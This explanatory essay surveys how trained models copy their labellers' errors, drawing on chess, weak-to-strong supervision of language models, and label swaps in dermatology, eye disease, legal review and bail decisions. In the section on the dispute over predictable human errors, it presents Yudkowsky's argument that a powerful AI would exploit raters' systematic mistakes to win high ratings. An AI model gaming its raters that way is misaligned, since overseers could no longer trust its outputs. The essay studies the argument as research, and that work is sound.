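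Wei and colleagues measured the networks' accuracy, not which new images the networks got wrong, so these results do not prove that the networks copied the workers' mistakes. People mislabel ambiguous images most often. A network trained on their labels therefore has fewer correctly labelled examples of ambiguous images, and may fail on similar ones for that reason alone.

The damage is also partly avoidable. Networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones, although Wei and colleagues found that they memorised people's errors more readily than synthetic ones. Some training methods use this difference in timing to identify suspect labels. One method, DivideMix, reached 92.6% accuracy when trained on the CIFAR-10 labels of which 40% were wrong, compared with 95.4% when trained on trusted labels. This approach works when a mislabelled truck still looks more like the correctly labelled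 trucks than like the automobiles. Identifying the errors would be harder if nearly everyone mislabelled that kind of truck.

### Chess players' mistakes

Chess engines, programs that calculate moves, are far stronger than any human. Researchers can therefore use one to score every move in a game and identify the mistakes without relying on a human expert.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a set of nine neural networks trained to predict the move a human chess player made, whether or not it was good. The games came from Lichess, a free chess site where a player's rating rises with wins and falls with losses. The average rating was about 1,525. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in one band of 100 rating points. The bands ran from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999.

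The researchers tested the networks on about 500,000 new positions from each rating band. The networks predicted the human move 46% to 53% of the time, and each did best on players rated close to those it had learned from. The researchers also tested two kinds of chess engine for comparison. Stockfish, which calculates ahead using rules for judging positions, matched 33% to 41% of human moves when the researchers limited how far ahead it could look. Leela is a neural network that learned by playing against itself. The researchers tested versions from different stages of its training, and the best one matched 46%.

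Weakening an engine did not make it err like a weak human. Even when Stockfish could look only one move ahead, it predicted the moves of players rated 1900 better than those of players rated 1100. When Maia could explore possible continuations before choosing a move, it matched human moves less often, by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Good moves are easier to predict than bad ones, so a high match rate could hide a failure to reproduce mistakes. *Introducing Maia* (2020), the Maia Chess team's announcement of the project, reports that even for the worst blunders, such as giving away a queen, Maia predicted the exact move about 25% of the time, though a typical position offers dozens of legal moves. Maia also predicted blunders better than Leela, which never learned from human games, in nearly every comparison. Leela is a control for shared difficulty, because any blunder that it also predicts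 could simply be a tempting move. Maia's advantage is evidence that it learned mistakes specific to people.

One position from the announcement shows a systematic error and the level at which players stop making it. White can win by capturing a pawn, but a different pawn move is tempting because it attacks the queen. The Maia networks trained on players rated below 1500 predict the tempting move, and those trained on stronger players predict the capture. The team had thought weak players might just play good moves interrupted by random blunders, in which case no model could have captured a style specific to players rated 1100.

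Still, Maia failed to predict about three quarters of the worst blunders. If many of these were random errors, a model that averaged them out should outplay the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues, whose theorem treats a model at low temperature as a majority vote, tested this with ChessFormer, a language model that learned chess from written records of Lichess games. They trained three versions, on games by players rated below 1000, below 1300 and below 1500. At a temperature near zero, the first two both played at a rating of about 1500, higher than any player they had learned from. The third did not exceed 1500.

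Zhang and colleagues attributed the difference to how varied the players' moves were. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, weaker players chose a wider range of moves than stronger ones did, so they made more scattered errors for voting to remove. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that this relationship doesn't hold between players rated 1500 and 2000.

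Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the version trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 in some positions. It also raised the share of moves that matched the engine's preferred move from 23% to 30%.

The two projects describe weak players differently, but their results are compatible. Maia's success shows that some mistakes are common enough for a model to predict, and ChessFormer's shows that enough of the others are scattered for a vote to gain several hundred rating points. ChessFormer's ceiling does not measure how many shared mistakes remained, because the model's fairly small size and its need to work out the position from the list of moves could also have limited its play.

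### Strong models taught by weak ones

OpenAI researchers have studied the same problem using language models as both teacher and student. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used small models to supervise large ones from the GPT-4 family, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to find out how well it could do.

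They summarised each result as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)/(ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the large model trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

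Students almost always beat their supervisors, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 sets of two-choice language questions, PGR was above 20% even for very weak supervisors and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it could exceed 40% when the student was only somewhat larger than the supervisor, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. For predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, PGR was usually about 10%.

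When the student was much larger than the supervisor whose labels it trained on, its accuracy, measured against the correct answers, often rose early in training and then fell before it had finished one pass through the data. The student had seen each example at most once, so it must have been learning regularities in the supervisor's errors that carried over to new questions, rather than memorising examples through repetition, as in the usual kind of overfitting. Shared difficulty cannot explain the decline, because the test questions did not get harder during training.

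Stopping training at the best moment raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language questions and 5 on the chatbot replies. A developer could not do this in practice, because finding the best moment requires correct answers. Stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels on held-out questions requires no correct answers, but it captured only about a third of the gain on the language questions.

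In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) show mathematically how a student could correct errors in its training labels, then lose that gain with further training. In their model, each case contains easy clues, hard clues or both, much as a photograph of a dog may show its face, its tail or both. The supervisor can use only the easy clues, so it guesses on cases that have only hard ones and gets half of them wrong. When a case has both, the supervisor labels it correctly from the easy clue, and the student can learn that the hard clue goes with the same answer. The student can then correctly answer cases that have only hard clues. Oh and colleagues proved that with plentiful data the student can reach almost perfect accuracy while disagreeing with some of its training labels. In their simulations, training the student until it fitted every label brought its error rate back close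 to the supervisor's.

Early stopping is one of several explanations for why students do better than they would by imitating their supervisors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists two others from earlier theoretical work: that the student can represent more than its supervisor, and that training restrains the student more strongly from fitting fine detail. It then analyses students that have the same representational capacity as their supervisors and are trained until they stop improving, and finds that the number of examples the supervisor labels also matters.

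Burns and colleagues also measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which the researchers took as a sign that students were copying some errors. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, the two give the same wrong answer in at least 10% of cases.

The researchers then looked only at questions the supervisor had got wrong. Larger students agreed with these wrong answers less often than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to fit the errors and were trained to match the supervisor's labels without early stopping. This held for both the language questions and the chatbot replies. The researchers suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting another model's mistakes from a limited number of examples. In chess, larger students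 did worse on a different measure, recovering a smaller share of the gap with a given supervisor. Passing the labels through a chain of progressively larger models reduced this problem.

### Letting the student disagree

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training penalty, called the confidence loss, that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers. Suppose the student gives "true" a probability of 90% but the supervisor's label is "false". Ordinary training lowers that probability, while the confidence loss raises it. This helps if the student's confident answers are usually right when it disagrees with the supervisor. Otherwise, it reinforces the student's mistakes.

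On the language questions, the confidence loss raised the median PGR for the largest student and the smallest supervisor from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student matched its supervisor's answers less often, mainly because it repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors. With the confidence loss, stopping training at the best moment added only about 5 points of PGR. In a few cases the student matched the correct answers more closely than it matched the labels it had trained on. The confidence loss did not help in every case, and it slightly reduced performance for smaller students.

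Another approach is to remove wrong labels before training the student. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activity whether each of the supervisor's answers was correct, and kept only the labels that the network scored highest. In one test, a supervisor that answered 43% of general-knowledge questions correctly labelled training data for a student with 13 billion parameters. The student scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen labels, 80.9% after training on the filtered labels, and 81.2% after training on correct answers. Across eight pairings of supervisor and student, filtered labels were significantly worse than correct answers in two, significantly better in one, and not significantly different in the other five.

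About 98% of the general-knowledge labels that passed the filter were correct, so this result does not mean that students can ignore errors. Training the filter also requires correct answers to similar questions, and the filter became less reliable when the task's format changed. A developer filtering a doctor's labels would need a different signal, because a doctor's internal activity is not available.

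*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers supervisors with a systematic bias, such as reliance on a feature that correlates with the right answer in most groups of people but not in a minority. Earlier theory had mostly assumed data without such biases. The paper proposes training the student on the supervisor's labels, then retraining it on the examples it is most confident about, using a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. Like the confidence loss, this method depends on the student being right when it is confident.

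### Errors that are easy or hard to copy

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues held the supervisor's accuracy fixed and varied only the kind of errors it made. They used a language model to compute a list of numerical features for each question in a set of science questions. The supervisor was a linear classifier that used only the first part of each list. The student was also a linear classifier but could use more of the list, so it could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly.

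The student did little better than its supervisor and repeated many of its errors. The researchers then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct answers and flipped a random selection of them, keeping the share of wrong labels the same. A student trained on these labels was much more accurate than the labels themselves. In a third version, the researchers added random errors to the labels of one linear supervisor. The student was about as accurate as the original supervisor, having removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. Theory predicts this pattern, including Li and Cai's result that a student inherits the part of a supervisor's error that the student can represent.

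Burns and colleagues made a similar comparison by fine-tuning whole language models on several sets of labels. Each set had as many errors as a real weak supervisor would make, but the errors fell on different questions. One set had random errors, and another had errors on the longest questions, a pattern that a model can easily learn. In other sets, the errors fell on questions where the large model was unsure, or where it was confidently right. The results varied widely between sets. Students overfitted much faster when the errors were on the longest questions than when they came from a real supervisor. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

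In the most extreme test, the researchers made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's opinion to every question, such as "I think this is correct", and asking what the student thought. Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% without the confidence loss, and from around 80% to about 5% with it. The students were as large as before, so their apparent resistance to the supervisor's errors had depended on those errors being difficult to predict.

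Human errors may be easier for a language model to predict than a small model's errors, because language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and a capable one may already represent how people reason and where they go wrong. Burns and colleagues list this among the main differences between their experiments and people supervising more capable systems. Another difference may make their results look too good: the same human writing contains correct answers to many of the questions, so the students may have needed only a hint about which task to perform. To test this, the researchers used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to supervise newer vision models whose initial training had used no labels. These students still recovered about half of the gap.

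### The dispute over predictable human errors

Researchers disagree about what these experiments imply for advanced AI. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a list of reasons to expect such systems to be lethal. In item 20, he argues that people who rate AI outputs make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best explanation of their ratings includes those errors. A system that learned to predict the ratings perfectly would learn what raters reward, including what they reward by mistake. Yudkowsky expects that a powerful enough system that pursued high ratings above all else would seek out those mistakes, with fatal results.

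Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected in an online exchange that the evidence does not show an obvious lethality of this kind. Rolnick and colleagues had found that networks generalised well even when wrong labels favoured particular classes. Labelling many images of a 1 as 7 is a simple, predictable error, and Turner argued that if such errors were as harmful as Yudkowsky believed, accuracy should have fallen steadily as they became more common. Turner also pointed out that the larger students in the OpenAI experiments kept improving with the same weak supervisor, but accepted that labelling mistakes would cause some real problems.

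John Wentworth, who also works on AI alignment, replied that a predictable error should do little harm until it becomes the most common label, as theory also predicts. He added that accuracy did collapse when the two labels were equally common. Yudkowsky's argument is about cases in which most raters are wrong, and the digit experiment did not test those cases.

Wentworth also estimated how much copying had occurred on the language questions, using rough readings from the graphs of Burns and colleagues. The supervisor was right about 60% of the time. When it was right, the student agreed with it about 90% of the time, so the student's own mistakes accounted for 10% of 60%, or 6% of all questions. When the supervisor was wrong, a mid-sized student agreed with it about 70% of the time, which is 70% of 40%, or 28% of all questions. The student was therefore wrong on 34% of questions. Wentworth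 attributed 28 of those 34 points to learning the supervisor's errors, which would make copied errors already the main obstacle to better performance.

Another participant replied that this counts every shared error as a copied one. Some of these errors would occur even if both models had trained on correct answers, because the same questions are difficult for both. When student and supervisor are about the same size, they give very similar answers whatever the source of the labels. The same objection weakens Turner's use of the trend with size, since larger students may agree less with a supervisor's errors because they copy less or because fewer questions are difficult for them.

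The large model trained on correct answers is the control, and the difference between its accuracy and the student's is the net effect of the wrong labels. Wentworth's figures imply that the supervisor scored 60% and the student 66%, so this difference can be calculated from PGR. If PGR was 20%, the model trained on correct answers would have scored 90%, and the wrong labels would account for 24 of the student's 34 points of error. If PGR was 50%, it would have scored 72%, and the wrong labels would account for 6 points. Burns and colleagues found PGRs across this range on the language questions, so inherited errors could have made up anywhere from about a fifth to about 70% of the student's mistakes.

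## The same cases labelled by experts and by a better standard

Burns and colleagues could measure the effect of wrong labels because they had correct answers to train a second copy of the student on. Researchers can sometimes do the same with real experts, for example by training one model on dermatologists' opinions of mole photographs and another on the biopsy results. Both models train on the same photographs, with the same hard cases, missing information and shortage of rare conditions, so any consistent difference between them comes from the labels.

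When one model is trained on expert labels and another on better labels for the same cases, the errors in the expert labels are ones that experts really made, not ones researchers planted. This comparison is the closest researchers have come to isolating inherited errors in ordinary work, but few studies carry it out in full. Some improve only the test labels, or change the model as well as the labels. Others compare a model with the experts instead of with a second model.

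### Skin cancer: dermatologists or biopsies

*Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification* (Hekler, Kather and colleagues, 2020) used two complete sets of labels for the same 804 magnified images of skin lesions, one from biopsies and one from dermatologists. Half the lesions were melanomas and half were harmless moles. Dermatologists from nine German university hospitals classified them from the images alone, with an average of 21 opinions per image. The majority opinion became the expert label, and it matched the biopsy for about two thirds of the images.

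The researchers trained the same kind of network on each set of labels and repeated the experiment ten times. They tested the networks on 384 of the images, always keeping the test images out of training, and scored the answers against both standards:

| Training labels | Accuracy against dermatologists' majority | Accuracy against biopsies |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' majority | 75.0% | 64.2% |
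| Biopsies | 64.5% | 73.8% |

Each network scored about ten percentage points lower when tested against the standard it had not learned from. A developer who trained and tested on dermatologists' opinions would have reported 75% accuracy, although the network was right about 64% of the time.

These figures are also enough to work out how many of the dermatologists' mistakes each network repeated. Let a be a network's accuracy against the biopsies, d the dermatologists' accuracy, and s the share of images on which the network and the dermatologists gave the same answer. Adding the two error rates, (1 − a) + (1 − d), counts every shared error twice and every disagreement once. The share of images that both got wrong is therefore

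w = (1 + s − a − d)/2

The dermatologists' majority was right on 250 of the 384 test images, so d is 65.1%. For the network trained on their opinions, w is (1 + 0.750 − 0.642 − 0.651)/2, or about 23% of the images. For the network trained on biopsies it is about 13%. In numbers of images, averaged over the runs:

| | Trained on dermatologists' majority | Trained on biopsies |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 250 images the dermatologists got right | 50 | 51 |
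| Errors on the 134 images the dermatologists got wrong | 88 | 49 |
| Error consistency with the dermatologists (κ) | 0.45 | 0.17 |

The two networks did equally well on the images that the dermatologists had judged correctly. Almost all the difference between them came from the images that the dermatologists had misjudged, and neither network had seen the dermatologists' answers for those images. Random errors in the labels should have made the first network worse on both groups of images, but it had instead learned to misread the same kinds of lesion as the dermatologists.

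The second network is a control for shared difficulty because it never learned from a dermatologist's opinion. It failed on 37% of the images that the dermatologists got wrong but only 21% of those they got right, so some lesions were harder for both. The first network shared about 39 more errors with the dermatologists than the second did, which is the net effect of the labels. These extra errors make up a little over a quarter of all the first network's mistakes, towards the lower end of the range consistent with the experiments on language models.

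Missing information cannot explain those 39 errors either. The second network saw the same images and correctly classified 85 of the 134 lesions that the dermatologists misjudged, so the images contained clues that the dermatologists missed or misread.

The first network also erred in the same direction as the dermatologists. It detected 70% of the melanomas and correctly cleared 59% of the harmless moles, while the dermatologists detected 72% and cleared 59% on the same images. The network trained on biopsies detected 76% and cleared 72%. The first network's tendency to raise false alarms therefore came mostly from its labels. Collecting more opinions would probably not have helped much, because a vote among 21 doctors already removes most random error.

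Hekler and colleagues tested only one type of network, on a small collection. Doctors had judged every lesion to be worth a biopsy, so the obvious cases were missing and the dermatologists' accuracy was lower than in everyday practice. Junior doctors also completed 92 of the 144 questionnaires. With a more ordinary mix of lesions, fewer labels would be wrong and inherited errors would reduce overall accuracy less, though a network could still learn to misclassify the difficult kinds.

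### Eye disease: majority votes and discussion

Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, from photographs of the retina on a five-step scale from no disease to the most advanced form. No laboratory test gives the grade, so the better standard is a more careful judgement by specialists, who grade separately and then discuss every disagreement until they agree. This process is called adjudication.

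*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared grades settled by discussion with majority votes. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 usable photographs. Discussion changed the majority's grade for 113 of them, making it more severe in 97. The specialists' vote had missed 12% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, and a vote among three general ophthalmologists missed 16%.

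The ophthalmologists' mistakes followed a pattern. Their majority grade differed from the adjudicated grade on 193 photographs, and a specialist recorded the likely reason for each. The most common reason, in 69 photographs, was a missed microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel), and the ophthalmologists graded 63 of these too low. In another 39, the disagreement was over whether a mark was a real lesion or an artefact, such as a speck of dust on the lens, and the ophthalmologists graded 33 of these too high. Dust on a camera can leave the same mark on many photographs, so a model could easily learn to treat it as disease.

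The researchers, however, trained the model on ordinary grades for about 1.6 million photographs. They used adjudicated grades for only 3,737 others, or 0.22% of the total, to choose the model's design and settings. Measured against adjudicated grades, the model had a 0.986 chance of ranking a photograph with moderate or worse disease above one without it, compared with 0.942 for an earlier model. But the researchers had also added training photographs, changed the type of network and raised the image resolution. Higher resolution alone brought the earlier model to 0.960, so the overall improvement cannot show how many errors the old labels had caused. The researchers listed training on adjudicated grades as future work.

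Their results suggest that a developer can correct one kind of systematic error by adjusting the threshold, the score above which the model reports disease. The researchers used the adjudicated photographs to set the threshold, and deliberately set it low to miss as few cases as possible. The final model detected 97% of moderate or worse disease, compared with 84% for the ophthalmologists' vote, but it cleared 92% of the other photographs, compared with their 98%. If graders are merely too reluctant to call disease moderate, a model trained on their grades can still rank the patients correctly, and a lower threshold compensates for the reluctance. Changing the threshold cannot correct a model that has learned to mistake dust for a lesion, because that error changes the ranking.

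Another way to get more from flawed grades is to keep track of who gave them. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) used 126,522 retinal photographs, most of which only a few of the 54 doctors had graded. Two doctors gave the same photograph different grades 45% of the time, and a doctor who graded the same photograph twice gave different grades 29% of the time. This suggests that about two thirds of the disagreement between doctors was random error and the rest came from lasting differences in how they graded.

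The usual method trains a network to predict the doctors' average opinion. Guan and colleagues built a network with 31 sets of outputs, one for each of the 30 doctors who had graded the most photographs and one for all the others together. When a photograph came up in training, the network adjusted only the outputs for the doctors who had graded it. For a new photograph it predicted all 31 opinions and averaged them. In a further version, the researchers gave some predicted doctors more weight than others. They scored every version against adjudicated grades by specialists whose own grades they had removed from the training data:

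| What the network learned to predict | Errors on the five-step scale |
|---|---|
| The doctors' average opinion | 23.8% |
| Average opinion, after an algorithm had estimated each doctor's reliability and corrected the labels | 23.7% |
| Each doctor's opinion, averaged equally | 21.9% |
| Each doctor's opinion, averaged with learned weights | 20.6% |

The photographs and the original grades were the same throughout, so about three points of the first network's error came from the way it combined the doctors' opinions. Part of the gain may have come from predicting each doctor separately, which gives a network more to learn from than predicting an average. The further gain from weighting suggests that some doctors' habits had been making the average worse.

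The researchers set the weights without using correct answers. For each photograph, they adjusted the weights so that the predicted opinions of doctors who had not graded it matched the opinions of those who had. Doctors whose predicted opinions helped to anticipate colleagues' grades received more weight, and unreliable doctors received less. Among doctors who did this about equally well, one whose errors were very different from the others' tended to receive more weight, because including such a doctor improves an average more. The method can therefore reduce errors peculiar to a few doctors but not an error that nearly all of them make, because the opinions used to set the weights contain that error too.

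### Knee X-rays: radiologists or patients

For some conditions, the patient can supply a better label than the expert. Radiologists usually grade knee arthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and comes from 1950s studies of white British patients. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Either the extra pain has causes outside the knee, such as stress, or the grade misses damage inside it.

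Researchers trained a network to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient had reported in that knee. They tested it on 1,295 patients who were not in the training data. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain was an average of 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Among patients whose X-rays received the same grade from radiologists, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of the original gap. Among patients with the same predicted pain, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network's prediction accounted for 43%.

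The network was given only X-rays, so the X-rays must have contained signs of pain that the radiologists' grades left out. Its predictions remained nearly as informative after the researchers adjusted for race, income and education, which suggests that it was not mainly detecting patients' race from the X-ray and predicting more pain on that basis. The predictions still left most of the variation in pain unexplained. They accounted for 16% of it among all patients, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grades.

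This comparison is between a network and radiologists, whereas a label swap would compare the network with a second one trained on the radiologists' grades. The researchers did train such a network to check that their training procedure worked, and it reproduced 87% of the variation in the grades. A network that follows the grades so closely would probably also miss most of what they leave out, but confirming this would require measuring how much of the racial gap its predictions explain.

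The first network learned from radiologists' scores as well as patients' reports. To help it learn medically relevant features, the researchers also trained it to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features that radiologists score. When they removed all Black patients from the training data, the network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse groups averaged 4.9 times as much. Changing the label therefore helped even with no Black patients in the training data, and including them roughly doubled the benefit.

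### Skin tone: similar weaknesses without a swap

Dermatologists and AI models both detect fewer cancers on dark skin, which could suggest that the models learned this weakness from dermatologists' labels. For the Stanford photographs described earlier, the preprint by Daneshjou and colleagues gives the share of cancers that the dermatologists and two AI models, DeepDerm and ModelDerm, recognised:

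| | Lightest skin | Darkest skin |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 72% | 59% |
| DeepDerm | 69% | 23% |
| ModelDerm | 41% | 12% |

All three gaps are in the same direction, but DeepDerm's 46-point gap is far larger than the dermatologists'. A model that judged lesions on dark skin exactly as the dermatologists do would have found more than half of the cancers. DeepDerm ranked malignant lesions on the darkest skin above benign ones no more often than would be expected by chance.

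A simpler explanation is the makeup of the training data. DeepDerm had learned mostly from images of white patients, and ModelDerm from images of white and Asian patients. The HAM 10000 model had a similar weakness, even though the cancers in its training data were laboratory-confirmed. Further training on the Stanford photographs closed the gap for both DeepDerm and the HAM 10000 model. DeepDerm's score for ranking lesions rose from 0.61 to 0.72 on the lightest skin and from 0.50 to 0.74 on the darkest. Without new images, training methods designed to treat groups more equally had failed to close the gap.

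On common diseases alone, the dermatologists recognised 93% of cancers on the lightest skin and 62% on the darkest, a wider gap than when uncommon diseases were included. But ModelDerm's ability to rank lesions no longer fell on dark skin. If ModelDerm's weakness on dark skin had come mainly from copying dermatologists, it should have been clearest where theirs was.

DeepDerm may still have inherited some expert errors, because the further training added images of dark skin and biopsy-checked labels together. Researchers could use the Stanford collection to separate the two factors. They could train one copy of DeepDerm further on the three dermatologists' majority opinion and another on the biopsy results for the same images. If both copies closed the gap, the main cause would have been the shortage of images of dark skin, but if only the second did, it would have been the dermatologists'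 labels.

Later reviews have tended to favour the shortage of images as the explanation. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, estimates that models' scores for ranking lesions are 0.07 lower on darker skin, and attributes this mainly to unbalanced training data. But a pooled gap cannot distinguish that cause from biased labels. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin imaging, cautions that balancing the patients would not be enough, because collections also differ in their mix of diseases, the type of image and how doctors confirmed each diagnosis. In one international challenge, the best model's accuracy, averaged over diagnoses, fell from 82% on familiar kinds of images to 59% on a more varied set, and it did especially poorly on diagnoses absent from its training data.

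### Legal documents: one lawyer's labels or another's

Lawyers have no test like a biopsy to show whether they labelled a document correctly. In a US civil lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents but may withhold privileged ones, such as confidential exchanges with its lawyers. Junior reviewers often do the first reading. *Predictive Coding Techniques with Manual Review to Identify Privileged Documents in E-Discovery* (Vinjumur, 2018) explains that one senior lawyer certifies the final result, so that lawyer's interpretation counts as correct. This standard rests on authority, so a junior reviewer's "error" may be a reasonable difference of opinion.

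First reviewers' labels can differ substantially from a senior lawyer's. Vinjumur cites a 2009 exercise in which a senior lawyer reviewed disputed judgements. At least a third of the documents that the first reviewers had marked relevant were not, and at least 3% of those they had marked irrelevant were relevant. A model trained on the first reviewers' labels learns from these errors, although the senior lawyer will judge its output.

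Webber and Pickens (2013), in *Assessor disagreement and text classifier accuracy*, trained document classifiers on labels either from the person whose view counted as correct or from someone else, and scored both by the first person's view. Training on the other person's labels made the classifiers significantly worse at sorting documents into relevant and irrelevant. It did less harm to their ranking of documents from most to least likely to be relevant, but a reader would still have to go 25% further down the ranking on average to find the same number of relevant documents.

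The smaller effect on ranking is consistent with the eye-disease results. Two reviewers may agree on which documents are most relevant but use different cutoffs for relevance. A classifier learns the cutoff from its reviewer's labels, and a senior lawyer could adjust it by checking a modest sample. The 25% excludes the effect of the cutoff and reflects differences over which documents belong near the top.

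Training a system on a different expert's labels does not always make a measurable difference to its accuracy. Marcheggiani and Sebastiani (2015), in *On the Effects of Low-Quality Training Data on Information Extraction*, used Italian mammography reports in which two equally expert radiologists had marked passages on nine topics, such as follow-up treatment. One radiologist marked about a third more text than the other. The researchers treated one as the authority and replaced growing portions of that radiologist's training labels with the other's. The two radiologists disagreed substantially, but the loss of accuracy was not always statistically significant. Because they were equally expert, any loss reflects a difference in style or interpretation, so the study provides little evidence on whether systems inherit outright mistakes.

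In *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence*, Roegiest and McNulty (2019) looked for such individual styles in the review of company contracts before a merger. Nine lawyers each marked passages on five topics, such as what happens if a company changes owner, in the same 50 contracts. The researchers trained a separate set of models on each lawyer's markings and ran all the models on 20 new contracts. They used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement on the markings, not on errors. Average agreement was between 0.74 and 0.77 among the lawyers and between 0.70 and 0.74 among their models. They concluded that the models had learned their lawyers' behaviour, though imperfectly.

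Similar averages are weak evidence of copying, because nine models could differ from each other as much as nine lawyers do without any model resembling the lawyer who trained it. Comparing each model with its own lawyer is a more direct test. Two of the lawyers also marked the 20 new contracts, and their agreement with their own models was 0.56 and 0.67, lower than the average agreement between two different lawyers. Fifty contracts may have been too few for the models to learn a lawyer's personal style. The models were also simple by current standards, and a more capable one trained on thousands of a lawyer's past decisions might reproduce that lawyer's habits more closely.

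## Court decisions and forecasts checked against what happened later

Later events can confirm or refute many expert judgements, though only another lawyer can settle whether a document is privileged. A judge who grants bail predicts that the defendant will return to court, and a stock analyst predicts a company's earnings. Researchers can train one model on the experts' past decisions and another on what happened, then score both models and the experts against later events. If the model of the experts is more accurate than the experts, random error was making them less accurate, as in Goldberg's study of psychologists. If the model trained on outcomes is more accurate still with the same information, the experts were probably also making systematic errors, which the first model copied.

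### Bail decisions in New York

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required the city's judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. The judges released about 74% of defendants, and 15% of those released missed a court date.

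The researchers trained a model, built from many small decision trees, to predict missed court dates from a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. They then applied it to new cases. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released later missed a court date.

Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges misjudged who was risky, as well as differing in how much risk they would accept. To check whether judges had instead recognised the risk but been reluctant to jail anyone, they compared lenient judges with stricter ones who had a similar mix of cases. If the stricter judges ranked defendants correctly, the extra people they jailed would be the riskiest of those whom lenient judges release. The most lenient fifth of judges released 83% of defendants, and the next fifth jailed an extra 6.6 in every 100. Those extra defendants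 could all have come from the riskiest 12%, but only a third of them did.

Sunstein (2019), in *Algorithms, Correcting Biases*, blames much of this on "Current Offense Bias", judges' tendency to give too much weight to the current charge. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that judges gave too little weight to a defendant's record. Someone with a minor new charge and a long history of missed court dates would then look safer than they are. The evidence for this diagnosis is thinner than the evidence that judges misrank defendants. *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) notes that Kleinberg and colleagues devoted only two brief sentences to it.

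Other researchers have tried to estimate how common such mistakes are. The UChicago Crime Lab (2024) counts a mistake as systematic if a judge misestimates the risk of a recognisable group of defendants, but not if the judge simply prefers to set bail in certain cases. A study of the same New York records, reported by the Jerusalem Post, found that at least 32% of judges made decisions inconsistent with defendants' actual ability to post bail and risk of failing to appear. The average judge made systematic mistakes on about 30% of defendants.

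Judges who can see an algorithm's advice also depart from it most often for high-risk defendants. According to the NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones. An override is not necessarily an error, since a judge may accept more risk than the algorithm's designers did or have information the algorithm lacks.

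### A model of the judges' own decisions

Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model on the same kind of records, this time to predict whether a judge would release the defendant. It never learned who had missed a court date. The researchers then took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and used each model to choose which of them to jail as well, until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter group of judges. The table shows how far missed court dates fell, compared with the most lenient fifth of judges:

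| Group of judges | Extra defendants jailed, per 100 | Judges' own choices | Model of the judges | Model trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth | 6.6 | 9.9% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| Third | 9.6 | 13.7% | 18.8% | 26.9% |
| Fourth | 13.5 | 20.6% | 25.4% | 34.9% |
| Strictest fifth | 22.3 | 30.7% | 39.9% | 49.8% |

The model of the judges outperformed the judges in every row, achieving between a third and a half of the improvement of the model trained on outcomes. The judges could see more than either model, including how defendants dressed and behaved in court. If they had used this extra information well, a model without it should have done worse. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that the judges were treating noise as signal. Models trained on a single judge's decisions also outperformed the stricter groups, so pooling many judges' opinions does not fully explain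 the improvement.

The remaining gap, between the two models, is the better guide to inherited error. Both models used the same recorded information, so courtroom impressions cannot explain the gap. The model of the judges had learned to weigh that information as judges do, including their mistakes. But the gap is only a rough measure, because judges may have aims besides preventing missed court dates, and a model of their decisions would reflect those aims too.

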